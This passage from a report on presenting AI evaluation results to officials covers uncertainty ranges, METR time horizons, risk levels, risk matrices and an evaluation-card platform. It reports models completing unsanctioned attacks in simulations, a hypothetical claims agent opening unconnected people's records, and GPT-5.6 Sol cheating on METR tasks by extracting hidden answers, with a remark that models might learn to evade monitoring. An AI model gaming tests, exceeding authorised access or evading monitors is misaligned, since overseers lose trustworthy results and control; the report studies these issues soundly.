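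The number of runs matters too, and Help Net Security does not give it. If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a guess, but it illustrates what the missing number would add. The Wilson intervals would be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between the two models would be unlikely to be due to chance, but "29.2%" would suggest more precision than the test had. By the rule of three, zero attacks in 48 runs would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 6% for GPT-5.5, so the test could not distinguish it from GPT-5.6 Sol.

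The same two models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own test. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes a new evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%.

| | AISI's test | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 48% |
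| What counted | Completing an unsanctioned attack in a simulation | Going beyond the authorised target |
| Safeguards | Cyber classifiers off | Off for GPT-5.6 Sol, not specified for Astra |
| Who measured | A government institute | The developer |

Both sets of figures may be correct, because the tests used different tasks and counted different things. But two officials who each received a different set would reach opposite conclusions about whether the newer model was an improvement. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. This is useful because a model may do better on situations that resemble its training than on new ones.

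AISI's later results came with a longer list of conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a test published in December, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated, well-defended company network in every run they completed. The models ran without their safeguards, the network had no security staff to respond, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. These conditions made the task easier than a real attack on a similar network would be. But AISI also noted that the models could do better with a larger budget or human guidance. A list of caveats is more useful when it shows whether each one makes the headline figure too high or too low, as this list mostly does. Otherwise an official can't tell whether to treat the figure as an upper or lower limit.

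### A one-page brief

To turn the earlier example into a brief, suppose a state benefits agency uses an AI agent to process claims, and a monitor flags sessions in which the agent seems to have opened the record of someone unconnected to the claim. In December, the monitor flagged 10,094 of one million sessions. Staff can't read them all, so reviewers check a random sample of 500 and confirm that the agent opened an unconnected person's record in five.

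Five real cases in 500 flags is 1%, which suggests about 100 real cases among all 10,094 flags. The Wilson interval for five in 500 runs from 0.43% to 2.32%, so the likely number of real cases is between 43 and 234. This brief is a made-up example, and nobody has tested its layout on officials.

| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | By Friday 22 January, decide whether the claims agent keeps its current access to applicants' records. |
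| Finding | In December, the monitor caught about 100 sessions, out of one million, in which the agent opened the record of someone unconnected with the claim. |
| Comparison | The same check in November, with the same versions of the agent and the monitor, found about 80. The difference could easily be chance. We have no figure for caseworkers doing this work by hand. |
| Uncertainty | The number caught could be anywhere from 43 to 234. Reviewers read a random 500 of the 10,094 flagged sessions and confirmed five. |
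| Who measured | The vendor's monitor raised the flags. Agency staff from outside the project chose the sample and read it. |
| What is unknown | How many cases the monitor missed. If it catches only half, the total is about 200. We also don't know whether the agent disclosed anyone's information. |
| Option 1: no change | No new spending. Expect about 100 more detected cases a month. |
| Option 2: limit the agent to one record at a time | Should prevent most cases. Claims that involve a relative's record take two days longer. |
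| Option 3: suspend the agent | Stops all cases caused by the agent. Every claim takes about six weeks longer. |
| Option 4: read 1,500 more flagged sessions first | 750 staff hours, or about $30,000. Would probably narrow the range to 65–155. Delays the decision by three weeks. |
| Date of review | 26 February, or earlier if a monthly check of 500 flagged sessions confirms ten or more. |

The decision comes first because it determines what else belongs on the page. It also helps apply INESIA's advice about results that would change the next step. If the agency head would limit the agent's access even at 43 cases a month, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision and option 4 would waste $30,000. If she would limit access only above 200 cases a month, the extra reading might be worth the delay.

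The finding is the estimated number of real cases, about 100. The total number of flags, 10,094, appears lower down, in the explanation of the estimate, because about 99% of them were false.

A comparison helps the reader judge whether 100 is a lot. NAAIMES recommends measuring human performance for a similar reason, to show whether a score of 10% on a test is strong or poor. The November figure came from four confirmed cases among 500 of the 9,870 flags, with a range of 31 to 201. That range overlaps December's almost entirely, so one additional confirmed case in 500 is no evidence of a trend. The missing figure for caseworkers is more important, because suspending the agent would hand its work to them, and they also sometimes open the wrong records. Without that figure, nobody can say whether option 3 would protect applicants' privacy better than option 2.

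The uncertainty line gives the range and the sample it is based on. The range depends on the 500 sessions having been chosen at random. If reviewers had started with the most suspicious sessions, they could not apply the 1% rate to the rest. The range also depends on reviewers having judged every session correctly. Each confirmed session in the sample represents about 20 in the full set, so changing one verdict would move the estimate by about 20.

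A report that names who did the measuring covers ISED Canada's point about conflicts of interest. The vendor sells both the agent and the monitor, and would prefer a low number of real cases. If agency staff choose and read the sample themselves, the vendor can't influence that step, though it still influences which sessions the monitor flags.

Missed cases also need their own line, because the reviewers read only flagged sessions and neither the estimate nor its range covers the other 989,906. The total number of real cases is about 105 if the monitor catches 95% of them, about 200 if it catches half, and about 1,000 if it catches one in ten. Without this line, someone who reads "43 to 234" could easily take 234 as the worst case.

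One option is to change nothing, in which case an agent would open the records of about 100 people a month without good reason. Each option burdens different people. Limiting access delays some applicants, suspension delays all of them, and further checking takes up staff time while the problem continues. The evaluators could not have worked out most of these effects from the monitoring data, so they would have to ask the staff who run the benefits programme.

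The brief has a review date because the system may change. The trigger of ten confirmed cases lets the agency act before that date. If nothing changed, a random sample of 500 would contain ten or more real cases about 3% of the time, so false alarms would be rare. But if the share of real cases doubled, the sample would reach ten only a little over half the time. A larger monthly sample would catch a doubling more reliably, but each extra session would take half an hour of staff time.

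### Evaluators as advocates

Some people may object that evaluators who attach policy options to their findings become advocates. This concern applies to Wei's test for choosing a capability, which is whether demonstrating it would "activate policymaker attention and action". Evaluators who choose what to measure partly for its effect on an audience can mislead that audience even if every number they report is accurate. If a team runs 20 tests and presents only the two most alarming, legislators will get a distorted picture.

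The damage could extend to the evaluators. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* attributes the success of evaluations in policy partly to good technical work and effective advocacy, and partly to their "air of scientific neutrality", which makes them acceptable across political groups. If this is right, evaluators who become known for pushing particular policies may lose some of that acceptance. Mayne's *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* warns that systematically overestimating a risk to get funding endangers the field's long-term credibility and draws money towards specific threats, and that any rebalancing is slow.

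A report that leaves out the official's options is still not neutral. An official who receives a bare number will probably either do nothing or rely on whoever offers an interpretation next, who may well be a lobbyist. Waiting for more evidence also favours some outcomes over others. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence can lead governments to systematically neglect certain risks. It cites the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, in which calls for evidence-based policy served to play down the problem.

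One practical answer is to have different people write the findings and the options. When AISI published its test of the simulated company network in December 2026, the advice came from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take services off the internet if they don't need to be there. He also cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. A year earlier, AISI was similarly careful not to present its report on trends in AI as policy recommendations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

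The benefits agency could do the same on one page. The reviewers would be responsible for the finding, the uncertainty and the unknowns, and the programme staff would be responsible for the options and their costs. The reviewers would then not have to defend a policy, and the agency head would know whom to ask about each line.

Having separate authors doesn't solve the problem of selection, because somebody still has to decide what to test. Stating the purpose beforehand, as NAAIMES recommends, helps only if readers can learn about the tests that produced nothing alarming. A legislator who receives a worrying result can ask the evaluator for a list of every test it ran on that model, including those it left out of the briefing.

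## Do scores, risk levels and probability words help officials decide?

Even a one-page brief is too long for many purposes, so dashboards, news reports and ministers' summaries often reduce a finding to a single score, a level such as "High", or a phrase such as "very unlikely". Researchers have tested how people, including officials, read some of these formats. The experiments below used climate forecasts, economic statistics and social programmes, not information about AI, so applying their results to AI monitoring takes some guesswork.

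### A score in hours of human work

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a score called the time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the measure and argued that the real-world meaning of benchmark results was unclear. Few officials can judge whether 62% on a coding test is a high score, but most know roughly what a colleague can finish in a morning or a week.

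METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases the scores on over a hundred software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model around eight times on each task, finds out how long people take, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. With *t* for the human time, *h* for the time horizon and *b* for the steepness of the curve, it can be written as:

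$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

When a task takes a person exactly *h* hours, *t*/*h* is 1 and the model has a 50% chance of success. If a model has a horizon of ten hours and *b* is 1, it would complete 80% of tasks that take a person two and a half hours, and 98% of tasks that take about 12 minutes. An agency head who heard "ten hours" and gave the model ten-hour tasks would see half of them fail.

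In January 2026, one of the measure's main developers wrote a note for METR (2026) about this and other misreadings. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, but METR has too few tasks to estimate horizons at 99% reliability or above. A ten-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can work alone for ten hours, because models usually finish much faster than people do.

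The score also doesn't carry over from one kind of work to another. METR measured it mostly on software and research tasks, and a follow-up found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve reading a screen and operating a computer. At that ratio, a ten-hour horizon shrinks to between 6 and 15 minutes. Officials at a benefits office would want to know this before letting an agent operate their case-file system.

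The estimates are also very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little sense in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. The trend across many models is more dependable, because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude and a twofold error barely changes the slope. So the score can help a legislator decide how soon to revisit a rule, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two similar products.

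### Three results for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how METR counted cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

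| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. That interval is so wide because METR had no data on several of the most informative long tasks once it left out the cheating attempts.

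Each way of counting measures something slightly different. A procurement officer wants to know how often the model does the work as instructed, so it makes sense to count cheating as failure. But this may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had found no shortcut. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's skill at the tasks, although a security official might care a great deal about a model that is good at finding hidden answers. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

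METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which together suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research work. METR's judgement would be more useful than any of the three numbers to an official deciding whether to call an urgent meeting.

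The cheating rate would be just as hard to interpret as a score. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught misbehaviour inside the company, because it would probably reveal more dangerous tendencies too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection.

METR's evaluation was independent only in a qualified sense, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

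### Levels that trigger safeguards

AI developers also sort models into levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, "High" and "Critical", which it applies separately to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Roughly, a model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well if the model is Critical.

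Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help people make known kinds of these weapons, and CB-2 if it could significantly help them make novel ones that could be much more destructive.

An official can learn more from these levels than from a bare score, because each level comes with a stated response. But the developer defines the levels, runs many of the tests, decides whether the model has reached a threshold, and can change the threshold later. When a developer announces that a model has reached a threshold, an official can infer that the developer believes the model has a certain capability, or can't rule it out, and has promised certain safeguards. The announcement doesn't mean that anyone has used the model to cause harm, and it gives no probability that someone will. If a developer announces that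 a model has not reached a threshold, the tests may have missed something, or the model may be dangerous in a way that no threshold covers.

Officials can also misread the labels or compare them wrongly. OpenAI's "High" is the lower of its two levels, though it sounds like the top of a scale. A model at High for cyberattacks may be below High for biological weapons, and there is no conversion between OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1.

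An outside body can sometimes check the risk level a developer assigns. In its June report, METR judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The level was more reliable than the score in this case, because the model seemed far enough below the threshold that its exact time horizon made no difference. The level is less reliable than the score when a model is close to a threshold. Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, one working week. Sol would fall below that threshold if METR counted cheating as failure, and above it under either of its other two methods. An official who was told only "below threshold" would not know that the result depended on how METR counted cheating.

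### The nuclear event scale

The nuclear industry has a severity scale with public criteria, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990. It runs from 0, for events with no safety significance, to 7. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each step represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. A rating depends on the event's effects on people and the environment, the damage to radiation barriers and controls inside the plant, and the failure of backup safety measures.

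INES rates events that have already happened, while developers' levels describe what a model might enable someone to do. A model at a high level may never cause an incident, while a weak but badly supervised benefits algorithm could cause a serious one despite falling below every threshold. Countries use INES to inform the public, not to decide on emergency measures, whereas a developer's level is supposed to change what the company does.

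AI levels could borrow the common criteria of INES. The country where an event occurs assigns the rating, using the same manual as every other country, so a foreign expert can check the facts and dispute the result. Published criteria don't guarantee a quick or stable answer, though. Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at level 5 in March 2011, then raised it to 7, the same level as Chernobyl, the following month after new estimates of how much radioactive material had escaped. A rating issued in the first days after an AI incident would therefore need the word "provisional" and a review date.

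### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with levels of likelihood along one side and levels of damage along the other. Each cell has a colour or rating, and officials deal with the worst-rated risks first. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such a grid can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

In an invented example, an agency uses a two-by-two grid to rate three risks from its AI systems. A yearly chance of 50% or more counts as high, and so does damage of $50 million or more, on a scale that ends at $100 million. The rating is "high" if both are high, "medium" if only one is, and "low" if neither is.

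| Risk | Chance per year | Damage | Rating | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers steal the claims database | 10% | $65 million | Medium | $6.5 million |
| The agent pays thousands of false claims | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| The chatbot fails for a month | 60% | $15 million | Medium | $9 million |

The false claims have the largest expected loss (chance multiplied by damage) but the lowest rating, because their 40% chance and $35 million damage are both just below the cutoffs for "high".

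This is not a quirk of three carefully chosen risks. In each of them, the chance and the damage (as a share of $100 million) add up to 75%. For any risk that fits this pattern, with *p* for the chance, the expected loss in millions of dollars is:

$$100\,p\,(0.75 - p)$$

When *p* is between 25% and 50%, both categories are low, so the rating is "low", but the expected loss is between $12.5 million and about $14.1 million. For every other value of *p*, the rating is "medium" and the expected loss is at most $12.5 million. An official who always dealt with the medium risks first would get the order wrong every time, whereas tossing a coin would get it right half the time.

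Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that a random ranking can beat a risk matrix when likelihood and damage are negatively correlated, meaning that the likelier risks do less damage. AI systems probably produce this pattern often, with many small errors and few disasters.

Ratings can also hide large differences. On the same grid, a 1% chance of losing $51 million and a 49% chance of losing $100 million are both rated "medium", though the second expected loss is 96 times the first. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%.

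An official may reasonably care about more than expected loss, and worry more about a rare disaster than about frequent small losses. The matrix doesn't reflect this preference either. An official who feared disasters most would put the stolen database first, but the matrix gives it the same rating as a broken chatbot. If the analysts have estimates of the chance and the damage, they can print them next to the rating so the official can decide how to weigh them. If they have no estimates, the rating is a guess and the official should know that.

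### Probability words

In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested whether readers understand the words that way. They gave 223 volunteers, mostly students at an American university, 13 sentences based on the 2007 IPCC report and asked what probability the IPCC's authors had in mind.

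The researchers assigned volunteers to four groups. One saw only the probability words, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two saw a numerical range next to each word, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one. In the two groups without numbers in the text, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range, compared with 41% in the two groups with numbers.

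Readers mostly erred towards the middle of the probability scale. Without numbers, the median reader took "very unlikely" to mean 33%, more than three times the IPCC's upper limit. With numbers, the median fell to 17%, which was still too high. A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. The table of definitions helped only a little. An AI developer that defines "unlikely" in an appendix should expect many readers to use their own definition.

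*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) found the same pattern in a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and numerical ranges next to the words brought their readings closer to the official meaning. The IPCC's definitions may be part of the problem. Budescu and his colleagues derived alternative cut-off points from how Americans use the four phrases in daily life. About 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations matched these alternative definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own.

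These readers were volunteers from the general public. A regulator who sees such phrases every week may learn their official meanings, but a legislator who reads one AI incident report a year is in much the same position as the volunteers. For that legislator, writing "very unlikely (less than 10%)" instead of "very unlikely" adds three words and removes some of the error in interpreting the phrase.

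### Ranges and trust

Officials and scientists sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that people will stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested whether this happens. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

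Across the four online experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and adding the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The first effect is small. If trust follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader who saw only the number would trust it more than a randomly chosen reader who also saw the range about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For the vague sentence, it would be about 65%. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number.

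The researchers then tested ranges on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Some versions gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, and others as an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they did not trust it or the statisticians any less.

In the experiments, the word "estimated" alone did not make people think a number was uncertain. In one experiment, giving a range without a best estimate significantly lowered trust in the number, but giving the range after a best estimate did not. In another, making the range half or twice as wide made no clear difference to how uncertain people found the number. They noticed the range but apparently couldn't tell whether it was wide. An agency head may have the same difficulty with the "43 to 234" in the benefits agency's brief,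 so the brief should also say whether any figure in that range would change the decision.

### How officials weigh the numbers

Officials can understand a number and still give it too little weight. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) surveyed 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies whose jobs involve evidence about government programmes. Each read about six hypothetical programmes and chose the highest cost at which they would fund each one. The researchers varied how many people a programme reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether it changed the final outcome or only an intermediate one. The best version of a programme had up to 1,000 times the impact of the worst.

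They measured the result as an elasticity, which would be 1 if an official's valuation rose in proportion to the impact. It was 0.33, so officials would value a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as highly (10 to the power of 0.33 is 2.1). In a similar experiment with 500 members of the public, the elasticity was 0.21.

Two simple aids helped the officials. Showing two versions of a programme side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26. Showing the yearly cost per beneficiary raised it by 0.20, even though officials could have worked out that figure from the information they already had.

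Suppose one AI safeguard prevents 100 privacy breaches a month and costs $20,000, while a better one prevents 1,000 and costs $100,000, half as much per breach. Consider an official who would pay up to $30,000 for the first safeguard and whose judgement scales like the average participant's in the experiment. Judging the safeguards separately, the official would pay only about $64,000 for the second and so would reject it. Seeing them side by side, the official would pay up to about $117,000 and accept it.

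An official might reasonably have an elasticity below 1 because they see value in launching a programme at all, or because their budget is fixed. But neither reason would explain why changing the layout had an effect. The results may not hold for all officials, since only 13% of those invited completed the survey and no real money was at stake.

In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos showed 1,713 employees of American cities and counties pairs of hypothetical programme evaluations and asked which, if either, they would recommend (*What policymakers want*, 2026). They presented the evaluations in tables of up to 15 features of the evidence, which they varied at random. The results are more worrying for anyone who relies on caveats. The table below shows how these features changed the chance that an official recommended a programme.

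| What changed in the evidence | Change in recommendations |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | +28 percentage points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | +8.9 points |
| Statistically significant instead of not | +4.2 points |
| 5,000 people in the study instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | +2.2 points (could be chance) |

Officials were just as impressed by a large effect from a focus group as by one from a randomised experiment. They also rated programmes with large effects as more reliably tested, although nothing else about the evidence had changed. If the same happens with AI reports, an official who sees an alarming headline figure may conclude that the test behind it was sound.

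Officials were also over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change rather than a change in percentage points. If an algorithm's error rate rises from 1% to 2%, a critic can truthfully report a 100% increase and the vendor an increase of one percentage point. Writing "from 10 to 20 wrong decisions per 1,000" gives officials the figures behind both claims.

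The two studies measured different things, so their findings can both hold. Officials in the first gave too little weight to impact, and officials in the second gave it more weight than anything else, but an official can consistently prefer the bigger effect and still fail to see how much bigger it is. Spohn and colleagues' study had a response rate of only 0.7%, and just 2.5% of its sample were elected, so its results apply more to administrative staff than to legislators.

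Officials may also interpret evidence to suit what they already believe. Toma and Bell list this motivated reasoning among the biases that earlier research had suggested or found in policy decisions. The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues offer only a limited comparison, because they tested the public. People who disliked immigration trusted official migration figures less to begin with, but showing a range changed their trust no more than anyone else's. Showing uncertainty probably won't persuade a sceptical legislator, but there is little sign here that it reduces sceptics' trust more than other people's.

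### Which short formats to keep

Probability words have the clearest remedy of these formats, because researchers have tested it on thousands of readers. The risk matrix is the weakest format, since it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one even when every estimate in it is correct. Scores and levels fall between the two. The arguments for them are based mostly on how they work, and the experiments above didn't test them on readers.

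| Format | Keep it? | What to print next to it |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | Yes, mainly for trends | The range, the kind of task, and any choice in the counting that would change the result |
| Developer's level | Yes, as a record of what the company has committed to do | The definition, who judged it, and how close the model is to the line |
| Risk matrix | Only as an index to the estimates | The chance and the damage for each risk |
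| Probability word | Yes | A numerical range in the same sentence |
| Count or percentage change | Yes | The numbers before and after, and the cost per case next to that of the alternative |

The findings of Spohn and colleagues suggest that an official may read the score and skip the text next to it, so a caveat that could change the decision should be part of the headline. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40)" follows most of the advice in the table but would still mislead, because the interval leaves out the uncertainty about cheating. A better summary would be: "METR could not measure this model reliably because it cheated on the tests. Other evidence suggests it is not far ahead of its rivals."

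## Can one set of data be shown differently to experts and officials?

An engineer who wants to repeat a test needs its exact settings, while an official mostly needs to know who ran it and how far to trust the result. One way to serve both is to keep a single record and offer it in several reader modes, each made for a different audience. Evaluation Cards, an EvalEval Coalition platform that Reuel and colleagues described in June 2026, has two modes, which the live site calls Researcher View and Summary View. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sanchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposed a separate reporting form with a similar name.

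### From a published result to the screen

The platform's software first loads catalogues of AI models, test results from a community collection, and descriptions of benchmarks (standard tests) that a language model drafted from published documents. It splits each entry into single results. For example, one record for the model GPT-4o holds scores on five benchmarks and their mean. The software files each of the five scores under its benchmark and excludes the mean from its overall averages.

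Next, the software matches names. It looks for the exact name in a table of known aliases, then tries again ignoring capital letters and punctuation, then strips a short list of known endings. If nothing matches, it keeps the original name and flags it for a person to review. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names each of models, metrics (scoring rules) and benchmarks by hand. The software identified 98.3% of the models and 86.7% of the metrics correctly, but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. A wrong match can merge two different tests, so that two evaluators seem to disagree about one test. It can also split one test in two, which hides that several evaluators ran it.

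Once the names match, the software computes four signals about the results and displays them in both modes. It repeats the process every day.

### The path behind each score

Reuel and colleagues use the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics tests, to show how much a benchmark's name can leave out. Their platform attaches a five-level path to every score.

| Level | What it is | In this example |
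|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that combines several benchmarks, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The 99.4% therefore applies only to the advanced questions in one version of the test. For MATH-500 itself, three organisations reported GPT-5 scores from 84.7% to 98.9%. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these figures as GPT-5's score "on MATH". A procurement officer would need the path to notice that a rival's figure came from different questions.

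### The four signals

In the formulas below, a result *r* combines a model *m*, a benchmark path *b* and a metric *μ*. The function pop(*f*, *r*) equals 1 if the record for *r* contains the field *f*, and 0 if it doesn't.

Reproducibility concerns whether an outsider could run the test again. For most tests, the paper requires only two settings: the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and the maximum number of tokens, which limits the length of its answer. Tests of agents also need the name of the software that ran the test, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. With *F* for the required fields, the flag is:

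$$G(r) = 1 - \prod_{f \in F} \text{pop}(f, r)$$

The product equals 1 only if every field is present, so one missing setting is enough to raise the flag.

Completeness measures how much of a benchmark's documentation the platform holds. It covers 28 fields, such as the benchmark's goal, its known limitations and the source of its questions. Each field gets a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a field with two of its four parts filled in gets 0.5. The completeness of benchmark *b* is the average:

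$$C(b) = \frac{1}{28} \sum_{f} s(f, b)$$

Provenance records who reported a score. With *ρ*(*r*) for the reporter's relationship to the model's developer, a score is first-party-only when:

$$\rho(r) = \text{first party for every report } r \text{ of } (m, b, \mu)$$

Evaluators report this relationship themselves, and a rival company counts as a third party. This signal also includes risk categories for each benchmark, but Reuel and colleagues describe them in one place as risks the benchmark carries and in another as risks it measures. A test built from real people's messages could carry a privacy risk without measuring whether a model protects privacy.

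Comparability applies when there are at least two reports of the same model on the same benchmark and metric. The software raises a flag if the gap between the highest and lowest score, *σ*, exceeds 5% of the metric's full range:

$$\frac{\max \sigma - \min \sigma}{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\min}} > 0.05$$

The rule checks for gaps between different setups used by one evaluator and between different evaluators, but it doesn't account for chance. If two evaluators each drew their own 100 questions from the same pool, and the model's true score was 85%, their results would differ by more than five points about 28% of the time.

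### One result in both modes

The AI company Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The model scored 84.3%. The record's section for the model's settings is empty. The table shows this result under the paper's display rules, with the platform's own wording in quotation marks.

| | Research mode | Summary mode |
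|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Missing: temperature, max_tokens | "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." |
| Provenance | Writer, Inc., third party, using its own test software | A company other than the developer reported this score. |
| Scoring | Accuracy, on a continuous scale from 0 to 1 | "Higher scores rank higher" |

The plain sentence about prompting is easy to read but describes the missing settings inaccurately. A prompt is the text that a model receives, and it doesn't include temperature or answer length. The warning depends on whether the evaluator reports both settings, not on whether they publish the prompt. A closer translation would be "The record lacks two settings that others would need to repeat this test."

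The software also attached the wrong description to Kimi's score. The description was of the full GPQA benchmark, which has 448 questions, but the exact score, 0.843434…, equals 167 right answers out of 198, the number of questions in the Diamond selection. Anyone who used 448 to work out a 95% Wilson interval would get 81% to 87% instead of 79% to 89%.

Summary View can also hide disagreement. When a model has several reported results on one benchmark, it displays the median, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*. A screenshot in the paper lists scores of 76.4%, 70.4% and 12.0% for the model QwQ-32B on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Someone who saw only the median, 70.4%, would not know that one source reported 12.0%. With only two reports, the median is the midpoint. Hugging Face reported 20.9% on the same benchmark for Llama 3.2, and the non-profit Arcadia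 Impact reported 61.8%, so the median would be about 41%, a score that neither of them measured. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models.

Summary mode adds a written caveat when scores diverge, and Researcher View lists every score with its source. But the official has to notice the caveat next to a single number, or know there is a reason to switch views.

### What the audit counted

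Reuel and colleagues also used the platform to audit public reporting on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The body of the paper gives 101,955 results and 12 interviews, while the abstract gives 101,843 and 10. The two result counts differ by about 0.1%, too little to affect the findings. Each of the four main percentages has a different denominator, which makes them easy to misquote.

| Finding | Counted out of | What it does not mean |
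|---|---|---|
| 96.5% lack at least one basic setting | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark path and metric | That 96.5% of the scores are wrong |
| The median benchmark's documentation is 10.7% complete | 635 benchmarks | That its creators documented only a tenth of it |
| 98.2% have only one reporting party | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark | That developers reported 98.2% of the scores |
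| 51.9% diverge by more than 5% | 181 groups of scores on the same metric from several organisations | That half of all scores are in dispute |

Basic settings were missing more often from developers' own reports. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' records contained none. These omissions make the developers' results harder to check, but they don't show that the developers ran worse tests.

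The 10.7% for documentation equals three fields out of 28, and it probably reflects the platform more than the benchmarks. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description on the platform. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. Since two-thirds of all benchmarks had no description, the median benchmark would be one of these. A benchmark with a long, careful published paper could therefore score 11% just because the software had not yet matched a description to it.

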